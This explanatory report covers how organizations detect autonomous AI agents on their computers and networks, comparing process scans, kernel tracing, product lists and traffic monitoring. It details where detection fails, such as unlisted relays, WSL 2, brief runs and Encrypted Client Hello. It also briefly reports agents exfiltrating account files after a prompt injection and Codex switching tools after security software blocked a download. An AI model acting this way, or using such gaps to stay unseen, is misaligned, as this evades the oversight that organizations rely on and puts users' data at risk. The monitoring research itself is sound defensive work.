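# Can organizations reliably detect which of their software components are acting as autonomous agents?

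## What a detector has to decide

On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces more text. Developers can connect it to other programs so that its output can run a command, change a file or send an email. In the most common technical sense, an agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known kind, and many run on office laptops.

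The people responsible for those laptops often don't know about the agents running on them, because an employee installs a coding agent, or writes a short script that does the same job, and tells no one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of this problem on Windows computers, cites a security vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of the AI software in their organizations. That estimate deserves some caution because the vendor drew it from customers of its own discovery product.

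An organization has to find autonomous agents before it can govern or even list them. A detector has to classify each piece of software as "agent" or "not an agent". That decision involves several questions that need different evidence.

### The agent loop

Suppose an employee writes a few dozen lines of Python to maintain a server, starts the script and types, "Last night's backup failed. Find out why and fix it." The script then works as follows.

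1. It assembles a prompt from some standing instructions, a description of the commands it is able to run, and the employee's request.
2. It sends the prompt to a model service, meaning a remote or local service that runs a language model and answers requests.
3. The reply names a command, say one that prints the end of the backup log.
4. The script runs the command on the employee's computer, with the employee's rights, and captures the output, which shows that the disk is full.
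5. It adds the command and the output to the prompt and sends everything again. The next reply names a command that lists the largest files, the one after that deletes some old temporary files, and a further one restarts the backup.
6. Eventually a reply contains no command, only a message that the backup has finished. The script prints the message and stops.

The model's request in step 3 is a tool call, and the program around the model, here the script, is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message. Codex resends the whole history each time, so every prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The model only requests commands and the harness runs them, so an observer watching the computer sees an ordinary program starting ordinary commands.

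Agents this small exist and work well. *mini-swe-agent*, a coding agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is bash, a standard program for running typed commands, and it runs each command in a separate process. The model can send a command as plain text in its reply, without the structured format that model services offer for tool calls. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model since superseded, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *mini-swe-agent* has a name and a package that an inventory could list, but if an employee copied its hundred lines into a private file, the result would be a product-less agent, with no installer, product name or signature to search for.

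### Three questions, and a fourth

Four other arrangements resemble the backup script from one angle or another.

The first is a plain chatbot, which sends a person's text to a model and shows the reply. (Many chat products now also search the web or run code, which makes them more like agents.) The second is a fixed workflow with one model call. For example, when a customer's email arrives, the program asks a model to fill in a support ticket through a single tool call, files the ticket, and ends the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes workflows, where the programmer sets the order of steps in advance, from agents, where the model determines what happens next. The third is an ordinary automation script, which has no model. It might check the backup log every night, delete temporary files when the disk is full, and restart the backup, all by rules that someone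 wrote. The last is a person using an assistant, such as a developer whose coding tool proposes one command at a time and waits for a click before running it.

These cases differ in whether the component uses a model, whether it can act through tools, and whether it chooses its steps without a person's approval. "Tools" is meant broadly here, as any functions that change or consult something outside the program.

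| Program | Uses a model? | Acts through tools? | Chooses its steps without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain chatbot | Yes | No | No |
| Ticket workflow | Yes | Yes, once | No, the programmer fixed them |
| Automation script | No | Yes | No, the programmer fixed them |
| Developer with an assistant | Yes | Yes | No, the developer approves each one |

The backup agent and the automation script do nearly the same things to the computer. Both read the log, delete files and restart the backup, and neither needs a person at the keyboard once it has started. A program can therefore run unattended without choosing anything. If the only difference an observer can record is the identity of the software or of the service it contacts, Canale and Soulis call the script a behavioural twin of the agent. Twins make it hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model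 is choosing the actions.

The question about approval is harder still, because the answer can change while a program runs. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in which Claude Code stops and asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place, and another mode skips nearly all checks. Terminal sessions now normally start in auto mode on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and in manual mode on Enterprise plans. A user can switch modes with a key press in the middle of a task, so the same signed program on the same laptop can change from a closely supervised assistant to an autonomous agent within minutes.

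Autonomy is therefore a property of a session, the series of model requests in one run of one task. Autonomy here means the degree to which an agent chooses and takes its steps without a person directing or approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) likewise treats it as a property of a deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product. New users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions used it in over 40%. Manual approval was the default when these figures were collected, so the share is probably higher today. An inventory that records only "Claude Code is installed" is enough to answer the first two questions but not the third.

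Whether the organization permits the agent is a separate matter. An agent mostly does what its user asked, with its user's rights, so watching it won't reveal whether the IT department approved it. Canale and Soulis treat authorization as a matter of identity and policy, which means identifying the program and then looking it up on a list. The company might approve a backup agent for the server team and forbid it in the payroll department, even though its processes and connections would be the same in both. A tool that reports "unauthorized agents" has to determine both whether a program is an agent and whether it is permitted, and it can get either wrong.

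### Which programs count

People who build and study these systems have never fully agreed on what an agent is. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Under this definition, the goal determines when the loop stops, and another model may have set it instead of a person. Engineers are close to a consensus on this definition, but there is much less agreement outside engineering, and even technical authors who measure agents use different criteria for what counts as one.

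Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that reaches a language model, remote or local; runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the file system or a browser. The backup agent and the developer's assistant both count, since approval is not part of the definition. The ticket workflow does not count, because it calls the model once and never feeds a result back to it.

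Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions. Read literally, this definition also counts the ticket workflow as an agent. Anthropic considers its wording compatible with Willison's, so the two definitions may differ less in intent than in wording. But there is a practical reason to leave out the loop. A provider can see a tool call in a single request, but it can see a loop only if it can tell which requests belong together. Anthropic can't reliably do that for customers who build their own software on its models, so it studied individual tool calls, and its definition fits what it could observe.

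Other definitions make the count vary even more. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, calls any prompt-and-response component an agent, with or without tools, so the plain chatbot counts too. By contrast, *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor for reserving the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, which none of the five programs in the table does. A company that ran these five programs would therefore report four agents under Weber's definition, three under Anthropic's and two under that of Canale and Soulis. It would report one if it counted only software acting without approval, and no agentic AI under the European wording.

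One response is to drop the yes-or-no distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) builds on a proposed spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. This seems a fair description of the technology, but it doesn't help much with a detector, because someone still has to choose the point on the spectrum at which the detector flags software as an agent.

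A definition may also cover more than any available test can find. The main rule in Canale and Soulis's detector flags a process that contacts a model service and has started a shell, directly or through another process. As they acknowledge, an agent that edits files from within its own process meets their definition but starts no shell, so the rule misses it. Detecting such an agent requires other evidence.

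### What to count

Even with the definition settled, the number of agents a company has depends on what it counts. Suppose 40 laptops have a copy of the backup script. Today 25 people each run it four times on their own laptops, and every run executes ten commands in separate shells. The company has one agent if it counts programs, 25 if it counts combinations of user and device, and 100 if it counts sessions. If it counts processes, the total is 1,100, including 1,000 shells that each ran for perhaps a second. The other 15 laptops have a copy of the script that could act as an agent but wasn't run today.

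Security products tend to count agents by user and device. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint treats an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, and their own detector produces one finding per tool and per user. Counting this way suits an organization whose next step is to talk to the user.

Listing agents one by one works less well when agents start other agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, consults models from other companies, and leaves behind an unexplained intrusion into a neighbour's network. They ask whether the copies and the original are one agent or eighteen, and they separate two tasks. "Thin" identification ties each action to a responsible person, and counting by user and device may be enough for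 this. "Thick" identification tells the agents themselves apart as lasting units with their own goals, which is much harder because copies can appear, merge and vanish within minutes. An organization's detector mostly needs thin identification, but a registry that lists agents individually fairly quickly requires the thick kind.

### Where an organization can look

Telemetry is the record of activity that computers, networks and online services produce. What it can show about the three questions depends on where it is collected.

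- On an endpoint, meaning a laptop, desktop or server that the organization manages, software can list the running processes, what started them, what they connect to and what is installed. An agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud leaves no trace there.
- On the network, equipment can record which addresses a computer contacts, when, and how much data passes. Encryption hides the content. The records do not show which process opened a connection, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic at all.
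- The operator of a model service can read the requests themselves, including the tools on offer and the results that come back. So can the operator of a gateway, a server that stands between programs and model services and forwards their requests. Here the loop is in plain view, provided someone can join up the requests of a session. What happens afterwards is not: Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, or whether a person reviewed an action further down the line.
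- A website can record how a visitor's browser is configured and how its user types and moves the mouse. This matters for agents that work by driving a browser.
- Source code can reveal a loop before anyone runs it, and accounts and access keys show which programs hold credentials for a model service. Both kinds of record describe what a program is able to do, and say little about what it did this morning.

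None of these places gives good evidence on all three questions. The endpoint, for instance, gives good evidence about tools but poor evidence about approval, because a click on "allow" happens inside the harness and may not appear in the operating system's records.

### Measuring the errors

A detector can flag a component that is not an agent (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). In a hypothetical example, a company examines 1,000 software components, of which 20 are agents.

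| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other software | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all examined components that are agents, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall, the share of agents that the detector flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate, the share of non-agents that it flags, is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged components that are agents, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate even though nearly three in four alerts concern ordinary software.

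These measures depend on the definitions and units chosen earlier. Suppose that 30 of the 49 false positives are ticket workflows like the one above. If the company adopts Anthropic's definition in place of Canale and Soulis's, those 30 become correct detections and precision rises from 27% to 72% without any change to the detector. Borderline cases also affect published results. Canale and Soulis left three AI components that are not agents out of the scoring on their test bench. Counting them as false positives would have lowered their detector's precision from 1.00 to 0.80.

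Recall is also hard to calculate in a working organization, because nobody knows how many agents the detector missed. Researchers get around this by planting agents on a test machine. They then know the true total, but only for the kinds of agent they thought to plant.

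## Processes and connections on the organization's computers

An agent that works on a laptop has to run there as a process, and the commands it executes usually start more processes. Windows keeps a table of these processes, and another that links each open network connection to the process that owns it. Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for agents by reading such records once an hour. It does not read prompts, conversations or documents. They know of no earlier academic work that compares methods of this kind on one test bench, so much of the evidence about these methods comes from their study, which covered one computer.

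### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the traces that an agent can leave on a Windows computer into six layers. The table compares two agents on the same workstation. Claude Code was installed and in real use there. The Python agent was a short test-bench script that imitated an agent's connections and commands.

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|---|
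| Software identity | File name, install path, publisher's signature | `claude.exe`, in a known install path | Only `python.exe` |
| Runtime structure | Command line, parent and child processes, loaded modules | Started two kinds of shell | Started one shell |
| Network | Open connections and the services at the other end | Connection to Anthropic's model service | Connection to Anthropic's model service |
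| Installation | Installed programs, services, extensions and packages | An editor extension, a package and a launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, tool definitions, chosen model service | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Windows' records of past runs, dates of history folders | Recent activity in its project history | Nothing |

Without the connection or the shell, nothing would distinguish the home-made agent from any other Python program. A scan can usually find it only while the script is running, whereas Claude Code can be found on a laptop where nobody has opened it for a week, because its files and settings stay on the disk. Environment variables, which are named settings that Windows passes to a program when it starts, sometimes help because many scripts read the address of their model service from one. Agent Detector checks for these variables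 and keeps only the host name.

Traces on disk can mislead, though. Using an earlier version of its product list, the detector reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line Copilot on the workstation, where that program was not installed. This happened because the Copilot built into the VS Code editor had begun to use the same folder. A running process doesn't prove that anybody is using an agent either. With administrator rights, the scan also found two background services, belonging to Claude Desktop and the Codex application, that run whether or not someone opens those applications.

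### Behavioural twins

Security products have long caught unknown malware by what it does, so it is natural to try the same with agents that have no name. Canale and Soulis argue that rules such as flagging any program that holds a connection to an outside service and runs commands cannot work by themselves.

Let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, which consists of the shape of its process tree, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. Let ι(p) be its identities, the set of strings that name a particular piece of software or service, such as a publisher, package or host name. The names of generic programs like `python.exe` count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of process running, not the product. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins when β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

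Any detector f that depends only on behaviour gives a and b the same result, because β(a) = β(b) implies f(β(a)) = f(β(b)). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b. A detector that produces a score instead of a yes or no gives both programs the same score, so any threshold low enough to flag a also flags b.

Canale and Soulis call the statement trivial, but it matters because twins arise easily. Suppose an agent keeps a connection to a model service and passes commands to a shell. If the same program connected to an index of software packages instead, it would be an ordinary automation script with identical behaviour. Some everyday tools come close to this. JavaScript developers add packages to a project with `npm install`, which downloads them over encrypted connections and runs their installation scripts in a shell. This activity is routine on a developer's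 laptop.

How much this rules out in practice depends on what goes into β. The richer the record, the fewer non-agents will match an agent on every feature. Many model services send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it, and an agent's next command starts soon after the reply ends. A package index gives no reason to expect either pattern. Canale and Soulis concede that such features might separate real agents from real automation, and they leave a detector built on timing and volume to future work. (Researchers have already used packet sizes and timing to classify encrypted traffic on the network.)

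The experiment is good evidence against rules that look only at process trees and the presence of connections, but it did not test richer behavioural detectors. The synthetic agents contacted real model services with an invalid key, so each request returned an error and no model ever wrote a reply. The agents then ran a harmless command on a fixed schedule. The twins matched them exactly, partly because these agents lacked the timing that might distinguish a real one.

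### Joining the service to the shell

Identity alone isn't enough either, because a connection to a model service shows only that a program uses a model, and chat programs make the same connection as agents. Agent Detector's main rule therefore combines two kinds of evidence: contact with a model service, and a shell or interpreter among the process's children or grandchildren.

To apply this rule, the detector must identify the service at the other end of a connection. Windows' connection table gives only a numerical address, which the detector can match to a name in two ways.

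The first uses the DNS cache. DNS translates names, such as that of OpenAI's model service, into numerical addresses, and Windows briefly stores recent answers to avoid repeating lookups. Agent Detector looks up the names of known model services in this cache and checks whether any process is connected to one of the addresses it finds. Its catalog has 184 entries for these services, including resellers and relays that pass requests on to a model provider under another name.

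Many providers, however, use a content-delivery network, a company whose servers handle traffic for many unrelated websites. The same address on such a network may serve a model provider at one time and a newspaper at another. Agent Detector gives connections to these addresses low confidence, and raises it to medium only if it also finds a shell.

The other way is to use a dedicated address range. Anthropic publishes the range it reserves for its model service, so a connection to that range identifies the provider without DNS. Such a connection gives medium confidence even when there is no shell. This evidence doesn't expire, but only a few providers publish such ranges.

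Other rules cover agents that the main rule would miss. One detects processes that listen on the ports that local model programs such as Ollama normally use, or that load the libraries those programs need. Another reports a variable that directs model requests to an unknown host. The detector ignores web browser connections because the organization's web controls already cover them.

The joined rule removes the twins that contact some other service, but it can still flag programs that aren't agents. Suppose a nightly script runs a fixed list of backup commands, sends the log to a model for a two-line summary, and emails the summary to the server team. If a scan catches the model connection and a shell together, the rule flags the script as a probable agent, although the model never chooses an action. The bench can't measure how often the rule makes this mistake, because none of its benign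 programs both contacts a model and runs a shell. Canale and Soulis list pipelines built on language models among the workloads that may produce other patterns.

### The test bench

The bench has 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents, and 9 benign workloads. The agents are scripts in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most keep a connection to a model service open, send a request every five seconds, and each time pass a command to a shell they keep open. Others use a local model server, drive a browser, or connect and disconnect. The benign workloads are three behavioural twins, five developer tasks such as `npm install`, and a loop of commands that inherited a variable naming a model service.

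Canale and Soulis started each program, waited eight seconds, and observed it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that window. Three simpler detectors, which served as comparisons, checked processes and connections about once a second:

- The signature detector looks for the file names of known agent products.
- The interpreter rule flags Python, Node.js, PowerShell or a similar program if it has a connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a shell among its children or grandchildren.
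- The any-process rule is the same without the restriction to interpreters.

They ran everything five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as an administrator. The table shows the results for the ordinary user, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Detector | Agents found | Benign programs flagged | Precision | Recall |
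|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 | Undefined | 0.00 [0.00–0.26] |
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 [0.39–0.91] | 0.75 [0.43–0.95] |
| Any-process rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 [0.42–0.92] | 0.83 [0.52–0.98] |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 [0.74–1.00] | 1.00 [0.74–1.00] |

The signature detector could not detect any of the synthetic agents because none of them is a product, but it did find the real tools installed on the workstation. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. Both missed the agent with a local model, because it had no outside connection, and the agent that controlled a browser, because it started no shell. The interpreter rule also missed an agent that ran on a copy of Node.js renamed `updater.exe`. Among the ordinary software on the workstation, the any-process rule flagged Claude Code, but also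 the VS Code editor and the program that draws the Windows desktop.

Agent Detector's perfect scores should be heavily discounted, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because they changed the detector after seeing its results on five of these cases. An early version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited variable. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use content-delivery networks, because its DNS cache lookup didn't match how Python and Node.js store their entries. The corrected detector classified all five cases correctly, which shows that the corrections work but is little evidence of how it would perform on unexamined cases.

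Without those five cases, eight agents and eight benign programs remain. The detector still classified all of them correctly, but the lower bound of the interval for recall drops from 0.74 to about 0.63. A detector with that recall would find all eight agents only one time in forty, so the bound is 0.025 to the power of 1/8. Even this bound assumes that the test cases resemble the agents in real use, and the test set is too small to give an error rate for a whole fleet of computers.

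Agent Detector also found the OpenAI agent and the intermittent agent in only three of the five runs. When run as administrator, it missed the intermittent agent every time, so its recall was 0.92 [0.62–1.00], while its precision was still 1.00 [0.72–1.00].

The scoring was also generous, because any finding of at least medium confidence counted as detecting an agent, even if it showed only a connection to a model service. The detector produced the same kind of finding for a script that calls a model but has no tools. If only findings that link a model to a shell count, the detector caught 10 of the 12 agents. That matches the any-process rule, but without its false alarms.

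### What an hourly scan misses

The detector missed three more test programs entirely. One agent reached its model through a relay whose address was written into the script and did not appear in the catalog. Nothing on the computer identified the relay as a model service. The behavioural rules did flag this agent, but they would flag its twin too. The detector found a related agent because one line of configuration named its relay in an environment variable.

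A second program ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Windows' history showed that `python.exe` had run, which is not evidence of an agent. The third ran inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Its processes and connections existed only inside that machine, so the Windows tables didn't list them.

Agent Detector can also miss agents that run longer if it scans at the wrong moment. Canale and Soulis ran the intermittent agent for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The agent called the model every ten seconds, closed the connection after five, and used a new short-lived shell for each call. It had a connection open during 18 of the scans, and Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 (38%, with an interval from 23% to 54%). Only four scans coincided with both an open connection and a shell. Agent Detector needs to find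 both to report an agent behind a content-delivery network with medium confidence, so it would miss the same pattern there in nearly every scan.

The detector can also lose track of which provider an open connection goes to when a DNS entry expires. An agent that keeps one connection open looks up the provider's name only once, so the detector can't identify the provider after the cached answer expires. In a test with four providers behind content-delivery networks, scans every 15 seconds found no attributable connection after 295 seconds, although all the agents stayed connected for the full six minutes. DNS answers for OpenAI last at most 60 seconds, and the detector could attribute that connection for 55 seconds in one repetition, for ten seconds in another, and not at all in the last. Agents that reconnect for each call are easier to detect, because each new connection usually brings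 a new lookup.

In the bench tests, every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, but in normal operation the scan runs once an hour. If the backup agent from the earlier example works for two minutes, a scan at a random moment each hour has a 1 in 30 chance of running during that time. If the agent's connection is visible as rarely as the intermittent agent's, the chance of catching it drops to 1 in 80. If detection requires the connection and a shell to be visible together, the chance is 1 in 300.

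Repeated runs would raise these odds if the scans fell at random times, but they may not. In the bench tests, the scans and the intermittent agent both ran on regular schedules, so each run sampled nearly the same moments, and shifts of about a second decided whether the detector found the agent. An hourly scan could miss a nightly script for weeks in the same way.

More frequent scans would help and would use little computing power. A scan took 154 milliseconds on the test laptop, and hourly scans used less than ten seconds of processor time a day. But even a scan every minute can miss the five-second agent.

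### Recording continuously

The alternative to scanning is to record events as they happen. Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool for Windows, can log each new process, network connection and DNS lookup, together with the process responsible. A rule could flag any process that looked up a model service's name and then started a shell. It would catch the five-second agent, and the log would preserve the lookup long after the DNS cache had dropped it. Canale and Soulis suggest this approach but didn't test it. The organization would have to collect and store far more data, and the rule would still miss an agent that reached its model through an unknown relay.

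A more detailed recording can show the agent loop itself. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that links what a model wrote to what the computer did next. The tool uses eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the functions that applications call to encrypt and decrypt traffic, and copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. A second program records when processes start, open files and make connections.

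AgentSight then connects the replies to the events using three clues:

- Process lineage, which ties every child process back to the program that started it, however many steps lie between.
- Timing, which links a reply to actions that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching text, where a command, file name or web address in the reply turns up again in what a process was asked to do.

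In the backup example, the model's reply contains a command that lists the largest files, and a moment later the script starts a shell with the same command. This match is close to direct evidence that the model is choosing the actions. Comparing replies with commands would also rule out the nightly script that only asks for a summary, because its commands don't come from the model's reply.

However, Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to watch agents that someone has already identified. To limit the volume of data, it passes on only events from those agents and their descendant processes. They evaluated it through case studies. In one, a coding agent read a web page with hidden instructions and sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model read these and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.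 The evaluation does not measure how many unknown agents the tool would find among other software, or how often it would be wrong.

AgentSight adds fairly little running time. With it switched on, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a program. The average increase was 2.9%, over three runs of each task.

The links can break when an agent leaves code for another program to run. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and tells cron, Linux's scheduling service, to run it every hour. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection to an attacker. The agent may have exited by then, cron is not one of its child processes, and an hour is well outside AgentSight's time window.

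AgentLoupe deals with this by labelling whatever the agent touches. When it recognizes a prompt in the decrypted traffic, it gives the process a numeric label that identifies that exchange with the model. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file's record gets the label too, and any process that later opens or runs the file picks it up. Network connections can also carry the label. In the cron case, the label passed from the agent to the script and then to the later connection. Labelling also linked two separate sessions after an agent in one had written malicious instructions into a file that an agent in the other read.

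On three tasks with Claude Code, AgentLoupe increased running time by 4.5% to 8.0%, and AgentSight increased it by 1.7% to 4.5% on the same machine. Most of the difference comes from passing the labels along. With label passing switched off, AgentLoupe's overhead ranged from −0.1% to 3.1%. The negative figure gives a rough idea of how much the timings vary by chance.

Treating every labelled process as an agent would inflate the count of agents. The script that cron starts, for example, is an ordinary automation script that an agent wrote. Its label is still useful for tracing responsibility. Labels may also spread too far, through files that many programs share. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but they haven't yet measured how often labels reach the wrong process or fail to reach the right one.

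In principle, AgentLoupe could find an unknown agent even if the agent used an unlisted relay, because it recognizes prompts by keywords in the text and not by the address they go to. But someone first has to attach it to the right encryption functions for each kind of program, and requests to a local model may not use encryption at all. The organization would also be reading its employees' prompts, which Agent Detector was designed to avoid.

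### Alarms meant for attackers

Many organizations already run security products that continuously record process behaviour and apply rules meant to detect intruders. Agents trigger some of these rules. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines rule hits caused by coding agents or by processes they had started. The data covers one week in June 2026 and comes from Sophos customers' Windows computers.

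Counted by the number of machines affected, 56.2% of the hits on rules that blocked the action involved access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% the execution of suspicious commands. For rules that only record activity silently, the largest groups were techniques for evading detection (38.5%) and communication patterns typical of remotely controlled malware (34.0%).

The individual cases show why the rules fired. An add-on for Claude Code used PowerShell, a Windows command language, to decrypt data stored by a web browser, probably just to automate a browsing session. Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When the security software blocked it, Codex tried several variations and then switched to another commonly misused tool. Sophos points out that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a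 human intruder from a simple script.

The Sophos data don't support using such alarms to find agents, because Sophos started with activity under agents it could already recognize. Its percentages show which rules those agents triggered, not what share of agents trigger any rule or what share of alarms agents cause. An agent that only edits text files may trigger no rules, and real attackers trigger the same rules as clumsy agents. Sophos also describes the overall shift as not yet large, and the records as a first look rather than a basis for firm conclusions.

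The alarms can still reveal an unlisted agent by accident. Sophos expects to adjust some rules to allow for known agents. An agent that isn't part of a product has no signature to allow for, so it would keep triggering alarms until someone investigated.

In one of their cases, a Claude Code process that later searched browser credentials had been started with an option that skips permission checks, and this option was visible in the command line. Endpoint records can therefore sometimes show that an agent began a session without supervision. They are less useful when the user changes the permission mode after the program has started.

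### Lists of known agents

The simplest and most widely available approach is to look for agents by name. Microsoft's security product for business computers, Defender for Endpoint, does this automatically. Shteinberg (2026) announced the feature in June, in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, with more than 20 types of agent. By late October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available*, it covered more than 50 agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS. MCP servers are programs that give agents extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The two totals count slightly different things, but the list has clearly grown.

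Defender identifies an agent when it detects a process belonging to a supported product. Microsoft's documentation lists these products, which include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, ChatGPT Desktop and OpenClaw. Each inventory entry gives the agent's name and version, the process, the device, the user and the MCP servers the agent is set up to use. It also gives the agent's "auto-approve" status, according to Microsoft's guide to the inventory. Defender is therefore one of the few endpoint tools that provide some evidence about approval, although the setting doesn't show what happened in a particular session.

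For some agents, a preview feature in Defender also inspects the user's prompts, the tool requests and the results as they pass, using connection points that the agents' makers provide. This lets Defender observe the loop directly instead of inferring it from processes, but it depends on the maker's cooperation. Coverage can also vary between Microsoft's tools. A separate preview page for administrators, which Microsoft (2026) documented in August, could detect seven named agents but block only one.

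A product list works for widely installed agents, because their file names and signatures are the same on every computer. The backup script runs as `python.exe`, which the list shouldn't include because most Python programs aren't agents. Adding more names can't solve this, since each employee's script is different. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism for agents of this kind in the vendors' documentation.

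Defender's customers can write their own searches of its process and network records, so they could look for unnamed programs that contact a model service and start a shell. This would apply Agent Detector's rule continuously, but customers would have to maintain the list of model services themselves.

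## Network traffic

An organization can also search for agents by monitoring its network traffic, without installing anything on the computers. This can reveal some agents that Agent Detector missed. An agent inside WSL 2 still has to send its requests through the office network, and an agent that runs for five seconds still leaves an entry in a continuous traffic log. But most of this traffic is encrypted, so the search must rely on where the traffic goes, how each connection begins, and the size and timing of the packets, which remain visible.

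### Matching destinations

Most network tools first identify where traffic is going. When the backup script from the earlier example contacts a model service, it normally reveals the service's name twice, first when it asks a DNS server for the address and again in the "client hello", the opening message of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The hello contains the server's name in plain text because one machine may host many websites and needs the name to select the right one. A sensor on the network can read both messages. A proxy, which makes connections on behalf of other programs, gets the name from the program's request.

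The sensor or proxy compares the name and address with a list of known services. Corelight, a company that sells network sensors, recently added more than 80 AI services to its list, with over 100 rules for recognizing their domain names. The services fall into 13 categories, including model services, coding assistants, agents, and resellers of other companies' models. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps has a catalog of more than 31,000 applications of all kinds. Defender can't discover an application that isn't in the catalog, as Canale and Soulis point out.

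Several common arrangements weaken this method:

- **Shared delivery networks.** On a content-delivery network the address alone isn't enough, so the sensor needs the name. Even a name can be ambiguous: huggingface.co, for example, also serves traffic that has nothing to do with AI.
- **Aggregators.** A company such as OpenRouter resells hundreds of models through one service. A match identifies the aggregator but not the model or its provider.
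- **Relays and private gateways.** Their owners can choose any domain name, so a public list will miss most of them.
- **Local models.** Requests to these never cross the network.
- **Laptops elsewhere.** An office sensor records nothing from a laptop on a home network, unless the laptop sends its traffic back through the company.

Corelight's statement that the network "sees everything" is therefore too strong. The list also takes work to maintain. Only 50 of the 184 entries in Agent Detector's catalog are model providers, and most of the others are aggregators, hosting platforms, web assistants and developer tools.

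As on the endpoint, a correct match shows only that something contacted a model, not that it took any action. If the plain chatbot, the ticket workflow, the backup agent and the developer's assistant all used the same provider, the sensor would record the same destination for all four and would not identify the process behind any of them.

Traffic to some destinations is better evidence of an agent than traffic to others. Corelight treats traffic to agent frameworks as a sign of possible autonomous activity. This is reasonable for a service that mainly agents use, such as one that rents out browsers for agents to control. Agent Detector's catalog has 11 entries for this kind of infrastructure. But the backup agent needs none of it, because its only tool is the laptop's shell.

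### Encrypted Client Hello

Sensors may gradually lose access to the server name in the client hello. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), a standard from March 2026, lets a client hide it.

1. The company that hosts a website publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS.
2. The client prepares two hellos. The inner hello names the website it wants. The outer hello contains harmless values in place of the sensitive ones, and carries the inner hello in encrypted form.
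3. The hosting company's server decrypts the inner hello. It then answers the client itself or forwards the hello to the server that runs the website.

A sensor on the network path can read only the outer hello. Corrata's *Living with ECH* (2025) reports that every outer hello the security company observed named the same server, cloudflare-ech.com. If a model service and a newspaper both used the extension on Cloudflare's large content-delivery network, a sensor that relied on the server name could not tell them apart.

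The website's name can still leak through unencrypted DNS queries and visible server addresses, as Rescorla and colleagues mention. If a company requires its computers to use its own DNS server, it can log the lookups there. A program that connects through a proxy still has to give the proxy its destination. Passive sensors lose the most visibility, especially on networks that let programs encrypt their DNS queries. The presence of the extension doesn't prove that a name is hidden, because clients without a suitable key can send a dummy version that the server ignores.

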